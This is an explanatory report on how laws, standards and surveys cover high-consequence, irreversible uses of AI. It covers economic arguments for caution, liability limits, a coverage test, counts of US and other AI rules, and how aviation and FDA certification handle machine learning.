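# Which High-Consequence, Irreversible Uses of AI Do Governance Frameworks Cover?

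## When is a use of AI irreversible, and when does a rule cover it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the laws, treaties, standards and promises by which states and companies try to control how people build and use AI systems. Much of it deals with reversible harms. For example, a bank can reconsider a loan it refused, and a shop can refund a customer whom a chatbot misled. Other uses of AI can kill people or set off events that nobody can reverse. Critics often complain that the best-known frameworks, such as the European Union's AI Act and the declarations of the G20 group of large economies, concentrate on commercial products and leave military uses weakly covered. Testing that complaint requires a definition of irreversible use and a way to tell whether a rule covers one.

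### What makes a use irreversible

Permanence matters when the loss is also serious. In a trivial sense, everything is irreversible, because time runs one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that an afternoon spent on tennis can't be recovered, and that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but needs no special precaution. He compares the rule American courts use for emergency injunctions, which requires the harm to be both irreparable and grave. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or when whatever can be done is not enough.

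An irreversible use of AI, on the definition adopted here, is one whose worst plausible outcome nobody can undo or compensate afterwards. It is high-consequence when that outcome is also grave, as with death, lasting injury, a long loss of liberty or damage to very many people. The definition turns on the worst plausible outcome because the usual outcome of nearly every such use is harmless. "Plausible" keeps out far-fetched chains of events, which could make a spelling checker look lethal. Four invented cases show the range:

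- **War.** A decision-support system, meaning software that recommends a target or an action and leaves the decision formally to a person, marks a house as an enemy command post. An officer approves the strike and the family inside dies.
- **Medicine.** A program that reads scans passes a tumour as healthy tissue. By the time a doctor notices, the cancer has spread too far to treat.
- **Policing.** Face-recognition software matches the wrong man to footage of an armed robbery. The officers who come to arrest him expect a gun, and they shoot him.
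- **Model release.** A developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that anyone needs in order to run it. Users then find that the model gives real help in making a pathogen. The developer can delete its own copy and no one else's.

A milder version of the policing case is borderline. If the man instead spends four months in jail, the state can pay him for the time but cannot give it back, and people will disagree about whether money is enough. Sunstein suspects that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that the useful question is often what a reversal would require.

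Most financial losses do not count as irreversible in this report. *Metis AI* (2026), a paper on which digital tasks resist automation, defines irreversibility more broadly, to include any legal, financial, reputational or institutional consequence that people cannot undo. Its example is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. Such a trade is final, but a solvent firm can cover the loss, so it counts here only if it could bring down something larger than the firm. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) ranks eleven categories of harm by how irreversible they are, with ecological harm first and physical or medical harm third. This ranking is of limited help in writing a rule, which has to sort individual uses, because uses in the same category can differ completely in how reversible their harm is. The physical harm category, for example,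 includes both deaths and minor injuries that heal.

### Irreversible for a person, irreversible for a society

The patient with the missed tumour loses everything, but the hospital survives and can withdraw the program, and the manufacturer can correct it, so the next patient is safer. A society can learn from this kind of harm, though the people harmed suffer terribly. After a nuclear exchange, or the release of a model that lets small groups make pandemic agents, there may be no comparable next case in which to apply the lesson. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) separates two principles for a similar reason, one for irreversible harm and another for worst cases that are catastrophic in scale.

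Scale can turn a limited harm into a widespread one. A radiologist's repeated mistake affects only that radiologist's patients, while a flaw in a program that a thousand hospitals run affects patients at all of them at once.

Harm that is hard to reverse can also build up slowly. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models what happens to human skill as people delegate tasks to AI, and finds that skill collapses once AI capability passes a threshold. In the model, a society that has completely delegated a skill cannot recover it through policy alone if the AI later fails. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided preserved 92% more capability than the baseline when the AI was highly capable. These results come from a model, and nobody has observed the process in a real society, but it is easy to imagine in air traffic control or surgery. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes a similar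 point about market dominance and infrastructure. A rule's timing matters as much as its content, because a late rule may be able to change little once institutions have built themselves around a system.

When the harm is to one person, a rule should require a check in each case, such as a second reader for the scan or a hearing before a deportation. The check should come before the first use if the harm is to a society.

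### Why the rule has to act first

Most law works after harm has occurred. Courts award damages, regulators order recalls, and appeal judges overturn decisions. None of these can reverse a death, so a rule on irreversible uses has to change what people do beforehand.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a mathematical argument against relying on close supervision during use. It assumes that the irreversible step takes no time and that its likelihood depends only on which actions the AI agent has available. Under those assumptions, the chance of catastrophe stays the same however many monitors watch and however quickly they react. This conclusion nearly restates the assumptions, and many irreversible acts take minutes or days, during which a person could intervene. The practical advice still holds. Taking an action out of the system's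 reach, or forcing a delay before it takes effect, lowers the risk in a way that extra monitoring of an instantaneous act cannot.

Economists had worked out by the 1970s why an irreversible decision deserves more caution than its average outcome suggests. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to keep a virgin redwood forest or open it to loggers, an example Sunstein retells. If the authorities keep the forest, they can still log it later, but the decision to log is permanent. Arrow and Fisher argued that the expected benefits of logging "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, credits both papers with the concept of quasi-option value, which is the value of the information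 a decision-maker gains by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose an agency is considering an AI system that has a 0.9 probability of working well and bringing a gain of 10. It has a 0.1 probability of containing a hidden flaw that causes a loss of 200. A trial would reveal whether the system has the flaw, but the delay would reduce the gain from 10 to 7.

| Choice | If the system is sound (0.9) | If it is flawed (0.1) | Expected value |
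|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, harm irreversible | +10 | −200 | −11 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | +7 | 0 | +6.3 |
| Deploy now, harm reversible at a loss of 5 | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |

If the harm is irreversible, waiting for the trial is worth 6.3 and deploying at once is worth −11. If the agency could reverse the bad outcome at a loss of 5, deploying at once would be worth 8.5 and the trial would not be worth running, even though the chance of a flaw is the same.

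With these figures, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also reject immediate deployment, so the table understates what Arrow and Fisher added. If the chance of a flaw fell to 3%, deploying now would be worth 3.7, and an analyst who compared it only with never deploying would approve it, although waiting would be worth about 6.8. The ordinary method makes this mistake whenever the chance of a flaw is between roughly 1.5% and 4.8%. When the harm is reversible, waiting is better only if the chance of a flaw exceeds 37.5%.

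According to the OECD chapter, there is nothing to gain from waiting if ignorance cannot be reduced. The quality of the trial matters for the same reason. If the trial lets a third of flawed systems through and the agency deploys whatever passes, the value of waiting in the table drops from 6.3 to about −0.4, and the agency would do better never to deploy.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that some harms come to light only when many people use a system, in which case delay teaches nothing and faster adoption can be right. In his two-period model, a regulator adopts the technology widely, sees whether damage appears, and withdraws it if it does. As an illustration, suppose the benefit is 10 per period, the damage is 30 per period if the technology is harmful, the chance that it is harmful is 40%, and the discount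 factor is 0.9. Full adoption loses 2 on average in the first period. It gains 5.4 in the second, because the regulator continues only if no damage has appeared, for a total of 3.4. If the regulator cannot withdraw the technology, the total is −3.8. Gans finds that a limited first rollout can sometimes still be worthwhile when adoption is irreversible, so his argument supports field trials, but it has little force where a single failure would be catastrophic.

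Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that knowledge arrives with time, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Each sector of their model economy has some probability of being unable to return to the old technology after a disaster, and that probability multiplies the expected loss from adopting early. If it is zero, there is no reason to delay. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, and that where regulators cannot tailor taxes to each sector, banning the technology in the sectors with the largest potential for harm until the risk is low may raise welfare. The two papers differ on how societies learn, but both find that irreversibility strengthens the case for caution. Neither estimates how much caution any actual use of AI deserves.

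Caution can also lead to deaths, which are just as irreversible. Sunstein observes that cutting fossil fuels may mean more nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. A hospital that waits a year to use an AI that reads scans well will lose patients it would have saved, and an army that goes without a better missile defence may lose a town. Irreversibility therefore cannot settle whether to permit a use, but it makes evidence gathered beforehand far more valuable than evidence gathered afterward.

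### Why the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Liability might address the timing problem, since a firm that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

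Inability to pay is the trouble with very large harms. In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the firm's problem as choosing a level of spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, *q* the probability that victims sue, *h* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. Society would want the firm to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) · *h*. A firm worth 1 billion that risks a harm of 50 billion faces at most 1 billion of it, or 2%. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 million and lowers the chance of the disaster by one in a thousand. To society it is worth 50 million, and to the firm 1 million, so a firm that follows its own interest will not buy it.

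Insurance does not reliably close the gap. Shavell (1986) shows in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that an injurer with $30,000 in assets who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay, so he may sensibly buy less cover or none. His other example is a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Limited liability adds to the problem by protecting shareholders' own wealth. Hansmann and Kraakman note in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that lawyers generally accept that this encourages excessive risk-taking.

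For armed forces, the weak term is *q*. A state can usually pay, but the family of someone killed in an air strike abroad seldom has a court in which to sue. When the harm is death, even full payment goes to someone other than the victim.

Regulation is still not sufficient, because regulators often know less about a risk than the firms that create it, and a uniform standard is too strict for some firms and too lenient for others. Shavell's model favours combining regulation with liability in most cases where liability is weak, and using regulation alone where liability is very weak. Regulation also costs more to enforce, because regulators check compliance whether or not harm occurs, while a court applying a negligence rule examines conduct only after harm (Shavell 2012). For irreversible uses, that extra expense lets regulators examine conduct while the potential victim is still alive,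 which a lawsuit cannot do.

### The kinds of instrument

Rules on AI come in several legal forms, and much confusion about coverage comes from treating them alike.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by agreement | The states that ratify it |
| Statute or regulation | A legislature, or an agency acting under its authority | The people, firms and public bodies within its scope |
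| Directive (EU law) | The EU's legislators | Member states, which must write it into national law |
| Directive (defence ministry) | The ministry's leadership | The ministry's own personnel |
| Technical standard | A standards body such as ISO | Nobody, until a law or contract requires it |
| Declaration | Governments, alone or together | Nobody in law |
| Company policy | The company | The company, for as long as it keeps the policy |

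A binding instrument is a law, treaty or regulation that creates legal duties. A ministry's directive can be strict inside the chain of command, but outsiders can rarely enforce it and the ministry can rewrite it. A company policy becomes somewhat more binding when the company repeats it in a contract.

Environmental law shows that a rule's wording alone is a poor guide to how much it constrains officials. Sunstein quotes almost the same sentence from a declaration (Rio, 1992), a treaty (the UN climate convention) and a city law (a San Francisco ordinance): where damage may be "serious or irreversible", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires less, since it only makes federal agencies discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a project would involve. Yet courts have insisted that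 agencies prepare this analysis before they commit themselves, and a narrow duty enforced in this way can constrain an official more than a broad principle that nobody can enforce.

### The coverage test

The coverage test puts five questions to any rule. It is this reference's own yardstick, and no court or regulator uses it.

1. **Does the rule reach the use?** Its scope may stop short, for instance through a national security exclusion, a clause that takes military, defence or national security uses out of an instrument.
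2. **Does it bind the actor?** A duty on the manufacturer does not necessarily bind the army or police force that decides how to use the product.
3. **Does it require something before use?** Examples are a test, a licence, a legal review or a waiting period.
4. **Does it provide for an outside check?** An actor that examines its own system has reasons to find it sound, and a trial that misses flaws can be worse than useless.
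5. **Does it punish a breach?** The penalty has to fall on someone who can feel it, which for a firm with few assets may mean losing a licence.

The answers can be "partly", and they do not add up to a score. A rule that fails the third question may still deter careless people, but it won't stop a careful person from making a first mistake.

A law counts as coverage even if it never mentions AI. Homicide law applies to a killing that software helped cause, and an airworthiness rule applies to a flight computer however it was programmed. Counting only instruments with "artificial intelligence" in the title would understate coverage, probably most in the areas where accidents kill people. Shavell noticed in the 1980s that heavily regulated activities tended to pose significant hazards to health or the environment, and those regulations remained in force when AI arrived. They may fit AI badly,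 for example where a duty presupposes a human operator, and the five questions are also meant to identify those cases.

A hypothetical European company sells hospitals an image classifier that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. EU medical device law covers software with a diagnostic purpose and binds the manufacturer. It requires an assessment before sale, involves an outside body for software of this kind, and lets national authorities penalise a breach. The answer to all five questions is yes, although the law was not written specifically for AI.

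The company then retrains the classifier on drone footage, and an army uses it to propose buildings for attack. Most of the code is unchanged, but the system is now dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The worst plausible outcome was one missed tumour and is now the death of everyone in a building. Medical device law no longer applies because the purpose is no longer medical, and the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, still governs the strike and binds the state, and a court can in principle punish a war crime. However, no outside body has to examine the classifier before the first attack.

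## What do surveys of AI rules show?

The five questions of the coverage test suit one rule at a time, but a country can have hundreds of documents that deal with AI. Several research teams have therefore taken large sets of documents and recorded which sectors and risks each one covers. In the largest of these surveys, national security is among the most covered sectors, which counts against the view that AI rules are mainly commercial.

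### The MIT and Georgetown map

The count starts from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, bills, standards and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, explains that the archive includes only documents that deal with AI directly and substantively. AGORA therefore excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include a regulation on how that act applies to AI. It also excludes much of the general law that binds makers of AI products without mentioning AI.

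Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model classify more than 1,000 of these documents. The model scored each document's coverage of each sector as 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention, or 3 for "good coverage", which typically means several sentences on measures, controls, or obligations. Public administration, scientific research, information, and national security come up most often. Hotels and restaurants, office support, and real estate come up least.

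*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports counts for the 684 US federal documents with major activity between January 2020 and January 2026. Some of the counts are below.

| Sector or risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 |
| Public administration, apart from national security | 392 | 269 |
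| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 145 | 56 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 |
| Risk: cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |

National security appears in 61% of the documents and finance in 14%. The last row is the one that bears most directly on irreversible uses, since it takes in autonomous weapons and AI help with biological or nuclear ones. Only 16% of the documents mention that risk. Even if all 112 of them also mention national security, at least 303 of the 415 national security documents never raise it. (An appendix prints the definitions of this category and of fraud in each other's place. If the counts had changed places as well, the figure would still be 255.)

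There are several reasons to distrust the exact numbers. In the pilot, CSET and MIT researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents before choosing Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. The MIT team reports that the model tends to credit a document with coverage whenever the document contains governance-sounding language. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the team also tells readers to disregard the high ranking of the "governance failure" risk because the model does not interpret that category well enough. Such errors inflate the totals, but they change the order of the sectors only if they are more common in some sectors than in others. They could be more common for national security because American legislators use that phrase freely.

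The make-up of the archive matters more, because most of its documents are American and many never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classes documents as hard law if they create, or would create, enforceable duties. Of these, only 43% are enacted, while 46% are defunct and the rest are proposals. A bill that died in committee therefore counts as much as a statute in force. The usual complaint is about the EU AI Act and the G20 declarations, so a map of the topics in American federal documents can't refute it, and can at most show that it doesn't describe those documents.

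### How far the defence acts drive the result

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a long law on defence policy that contains a few dozen AI provisions. The archive's staff enter each AI-related part of the act as a separate document. A short law devoted wholly to AI may be a single entry.

Defence acts' share of enacted AI legislation depends heavily on the unit of counting. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Five defence acts account for 111 of these documents, or 76%. The other 36 come from 19 separate laws, on subjects as varied as energy conservation and airport operations. Counted by statute, defence acts are 5 of the 24 laws, or 21%. Neither unit is obviously the right one, but an argument should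 not rely heavily on a share that varies this much with how an archivist divides statutes.

The military emphasis therefore remains when only enacted documents are counted. The most common field of application among the 147 documents was "military and public safety", a category that also includes intelligence and disaster response. Human annotators assigned that label, so the result does not depend on the language model, though it does depend on including the defence acts.

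The defence acts matter less in the wider set of 684 documents, which includes bills and executive orders. The Emerging Technology Observatory found 37 more AI sections in the act signed in December 2025, which brings the total to 148. If all 148 are among the 684 and cover national security well, removing them would leave 536 documents. Of these, 267, or about half, would mention the sector and 134 would cover it well, twice as many as cover health care well in the full set. The estimate is rough because the remaining documents may include failed drafts of defence acts. Still, American lawmakers and officials seem to write a great deal about AI and national security outside the yearly defence act.

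### Scoring for enforcement

The MIT scale measures how extensively a document covers a subject, but not whether it obliges anyone to do anything. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to measure obligation by scoring 21 well-known instruments, including the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and several AI companies' safety frameworks, against 29 risks. An instrument scores 0 if it ignores a risk, 1 if it mentions the risk only in a preamble or a list of principles, 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if its provisions are backed by measures such as audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body.

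The mean score over all 609 combinations was 0.64. Franklin then grouped the risks into eight categories, which gives 168 combinations of instrument and category. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% (three or four combinations) scored 3. Nearly all the enforcement is in two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

The EU AI Act scored only 0.5 in the category "security and conflict", probably in part because it excludes military systems. The category averaged 0.73, third highest of the eight, but three company frameworks that scored 2.3, 2.3 and 2.0 raise that average. The other 18 instruments average about 0.49, so the AI Act is typical of that group. The company frameworks mostly address what customers or intruders might do with a model and contain little about how an army should use one.

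The mean of 0.64 is a poor measure of gaps because every instrument that leaves a risk out lowers it, even if another instrument covers that risk fully. If each of the 29 risks were covered by exactly one of the 21 instruments, fully and with penalties, every risk would have an enforced rule, but the mean would be 0.14. A law on online platforms, for example, lowers the mean by not dealing with nuclear escalation, though nobody expects it to. Franklin's more telling finding is that eleven risks, including protocols for autonomous escalation and coordination in a crisis, score close to zero in all 21 instruments. This finding holds only for the instruments on the list, which Franklin chose for prominence, geographic spread and relevance to the most advanced models, so it would miss a less famous rule that covers one of these risks.

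The scores are also one person's judgement, though Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind them and invited disagreement, so readers can check them. Even trained readers with a written codebook disagree on this kind of task. When Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of annotators label the same 21 documents, agreement was 0.83 overall and as low as 0.43 for some labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A gap between 0.5 and 0.7 in a single author's matrix is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The scarcity of 3s is more reliable, because it is easier to judge whether a text contains a penalty than whether its provisions are specific.

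The rubric has two further limits for irreversible uses. A score of 2 covers both a legal duty without a penalty and a company's voluntary promise, so it does not distinguish binding instruments from voluntary ones. The scores also do not reflect timing, so a fine after a death and a licence required before first use can both score 3.

### Rules that outsiders cannot see

All of these counts assume that the rules are available to read. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, checked that assumption more carefully than most. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, in the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They recorded a "confirmed absence" of rules on a topic only after they had searched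 the jurisdiction's gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites and an outside expert had reviewed the result. If they could not complete a search, they marked the topic "coverage uncertain" until they could resolve it.

The survey excludes defence and national security. Governments often regulate AI in these areas through unpublished instruments, so a researcher who finds no rule cannot confirm that none exists. The survey's count of 127 prohibitions therefore does not cover autonomous weapons or military escalation, and the missing entries are not evidence that the twenty jurisdictions have no rules on them.

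Secrecy also distorts counts that do include the military. Suppose two countries each have 40 rules on military AI, and one publishes 30 of them while the other publishes 5. A survey would find six times as many rules in the first country. Secrecy also skews comparisons between sectors, because a law on medical devices must be public for manufacturers to follow it, while a commander's order on the use of targeting software can stay secret. Published totals are close to a full count for most civilian rules but only a minimum for military ones, so surveys will tend to understate the military share. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that classified documents may be missing from their data, in which case the MIT map, if anything, understates the prominence of national security.

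Secret rules can still meet the coverage test. An unpublished order can apply to a use of AI, bind the soldiers concerned and require testing before the first strike. An inspector general or a parliamentary committee with security clearance may check that the soldiers obeyed. But the public cannot confirm any of this, and a rule that might exist offers little assurance to someone outside the armed forces. Coverage of much of military AI should therefore be recorded as "unknown" rather than "no", and disclosure has to come before anyone can judge whether new rules are needed.

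### Mentioning a domain and constraining it

The second part of the Emerging Technology Observatory's analysis examined what published military provisions require, sorting the 147 enacted documents by method. Most of them commission studies, assess impacts, fund research or training, bring people together or require further policies to be written. Very few set performance requirements or otherwise place concrete demands on AI systems. One provision orders a pilot programme on using AI to plan aerial refuelling, and another funds courses for school-age cadets in subjects that include AI. Some of the provisions that the annotators labelled as governing safety aim to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously without a GPS signal. This may well prevent accidents, but it also extends what the systems can do without a person.

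Civilian rules, like military ones, contain many provisions but impose few constraints. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions in their twenty jurisdictions are in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing and verifying models, six are in binding law, and 90 allow or require the party concerned to assess itself. Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions, the strictest kind, 27 name no way to detect a breach. The complaint that commercial uses are well governed while military ones are not therefore overstates how well commercial uses are governed.

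*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) records legal force separately from content, so that a detailed recommendation is not mistaken for a legal duty. According to the paper, this method measures what a government's policies provide on paper, not whether anyone enforces them.

Measures of depth can rank rules in the wrong order. On the MIT scale, a one-sentence law that bans a use and punishes it with prison would probably get a 2, because good coverage typically takes several sentences, while a page of instructions for a refuelling pilot could get a 3.

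## How are aircraft, medicine, cars, power grids and finance covered?

The surveys leave out many older safety laws that apply to AI but don't mention it. The strictest of these are in aviation, which shows what full coverage involves and what happens when a new technology can't meet a rule's evidence requirements.

### Aircraft: permission before the first passenger

An airline cannot carry passengers in a new model of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in the US, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does it in the EU. The manufacturer must list the ways each system could fail, work out what each failure would do to the aircraft, and show that the worse a failure's effects, the less likely it is. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains the binding rule for large aeroplanes, gives the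 figures engineers normally work to.

| Failure | Effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | A crew that may be unable to cope, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million or less |
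| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The rule requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type. It also forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, and the FAA seldom accepts the argument that such a failure is very unlikely.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once every million flight hours, and failures in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one every ten million hours. Engineers assumed that an aircraft might have a hundred different failures capable of destroying it, and divided that rate equally among them, which allowed each failure a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour.

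Aircraft certification depends on rating the severity of each failure correctly. Engineers on the Boeing 737 MAX rated an unwanted activation of one flight-control program as less than catastrophic, and the program acted on the reading of a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congress passed a new certification law in 2020, and the FAA's guidance now puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

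### Why testing cannot establish one in a billion

Suppose a neural network controls an aircraft for *n* hours without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is *p* per hour, the chance of such a clean run is about e^(−*pn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *p*, testers need a run long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *n* = 2.996/*p*, or roughly 3/*p*

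Under the statistical rule of three, *n* hours of testing without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. Showing a rate below one in a billion therefore takes about 3 billion hours, which is about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining produces a different network, so strictly the count then starts again from zero. The FAA may treat a calculated probability of up to three times the target as close enough, but the test would still need about a billion hours.

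A thousand computers, each running a simulation a thousand times faster than real time, could cover 3 billion hours in about four months. The result would be only as good as the simulator, whose designers know least about the rarest conditions.

The problem predates machine learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of any life-critical software. It also questioned the usual remedy of running several separately written programs side by side. If three programs each fail independently once in 1,000 hours, all three fail together once in a billion hours, and 3,000 hours of testing would be enough for each. But if only 1% of the failures are common to all three, the combined rate is one in 100,000 hours, ten thousand times the target of one in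 a billion. Neural networks trained on similar pictures of runways could easily share a weakness in fog. EASA therefore advises designers who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated.

Regulators certify ordinary flight software through development assurance. Engineers write down every requirement, trace it to the code that fulfils it, and verify the result. The required rigour increases with the severity of a possible malfunction, from level E up to level A, which is for software that could cause a catastrophe. Confidence in the software comes from knowing why each part of the program is there, not from a measured failure rate.

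A trained neural network undermines that confidence. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer from three aerospace companies, points out that a network's behaviour comes from its training data and that people cannot read its numerical weights as they would read code. One standard check measures whether the tests have exercised every part of the program. Because every neuron takes some part in every calculation, a single test case can score 100% and reveal almost nothing. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that the industry "lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI".

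### What the aviation regulators allow so far

Europe comes close to banning machine learning in the most critical aircraft functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's 2024 guidance would at first accept no machine-learning component at level A or B, the two most critical levels. A joint committee of European and American engineers, with regulators taking part, is writing a common standard, but the first edition covers only levels C and D because the members could not agree on the higher ones. The committee had planned to publish it in mid-2026, but *WG 114*, the committee's page on the website of the European standards body EUROCAE, still lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026.

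EASA is also writing its own rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments it had received, and that a second proposal would apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has drafted guidance on advanced automation, including operations with no person present. Existing certification law still applies while these texts are unfinished, and EASA can attach special conditions to individual projects. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough.

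The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. Its best-known trial involves a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function, where the pilot always decides, and agreed on what evidence would show compliance. The FAA also intends to begin with networks that stay fixed after training, because learning in flight would change the approved product.

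Neither approach has produced a method for level A. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) explored one in FAA-sponsored research, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. Their hypothetical system uses three cameras and neural networks to steer an aircraft to the runway's centre line after touchdown. They found their form of safety argument promising but said it needed more work. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report from the FAA's research programme, concludes that certification needs significant advances before AI can safely enter such systems.

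This caution can keep potentially life-saving systems out of aircraft. Paul and colleagues mention Helios Airways Flight 522, which crashed in 2005 after its pilots became incapacitated. An automatic landing system might save such a flight. Even so, the applicant must show that a system is safe enough before passengers rely on it.

### After approval, and inside the regulator

After an aircraft is certified, its manufacturer must collect and analyse data on failures, and report and investigate potentially unsafe conditions, according to EASA's guidance. The regulator can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to fix or inspect every aircraft of that type. For machine learning, EASA would add monitoring of whether conditions in service still match those the designers assumed.

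Regulators delegate part of the work to manufacturers, which makes the outside check less independent. In July 2026, after reviewing the company's safety for eight months, the FAA again allowed Boeing to sign the airworthiness certificates of newly built 737 MAXs and 787s itself (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). These certificates cover individual aircraft, not new designs. It helps that the FAA can withdraw the authority it delegates.

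Governance frameworks cover AI in aviation less fully when the FAA itself is the user. The FAA runs American air traffic control and is introducing an AI tool called SMART to help manage traffic. A company selling a comparable system for the cockpit would have to persuade someone else that it was safe. Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*, reported that 23 members of the House transportation committee had asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to review SMART. They worried that it might interfere with controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information, though these fears may prove unfounded. The FAA has also used SMART to monitor a Starship test flight and is exploring AI for certification work, according to Daleo (2026), in *Bedford*.

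### Medicine: approval that depends on intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also decides before sale whether to allow a product, but sets no general numerical target. It sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of the riskiest devices must show that their products are safe and effective, usually with clinical data. Most AI devices take an easier route, called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. By July 2025 the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries, most of them for medical imaging.

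The rule of three also applies here, so a program that finds all 300 tumours in a test set could still have a true miss rate of 1%. A 1% failure rate would be unacceptable in an aircraft, but radiologists miss tumours too, so it is reasonable to compare the program with current practice. The weakness of judging each device by its equivalence to an earlier one is that small differences can add up, until the latest device has little in common with the product that supplied the original evidence.

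The FDA handles retraining differently from the aviation regulators. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI in December 2024. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the likely effects on patients. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. How well this protects patients depends on the pass marks in the plan.

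The FDA does not review some decision-support software. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a device if it meets four conditions: it must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that person independently review the basis for them. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance further, saying it would not enforce device rules against some programs that offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The exemption relies on doctors actually reviewing the reasoning, even when they are busy.

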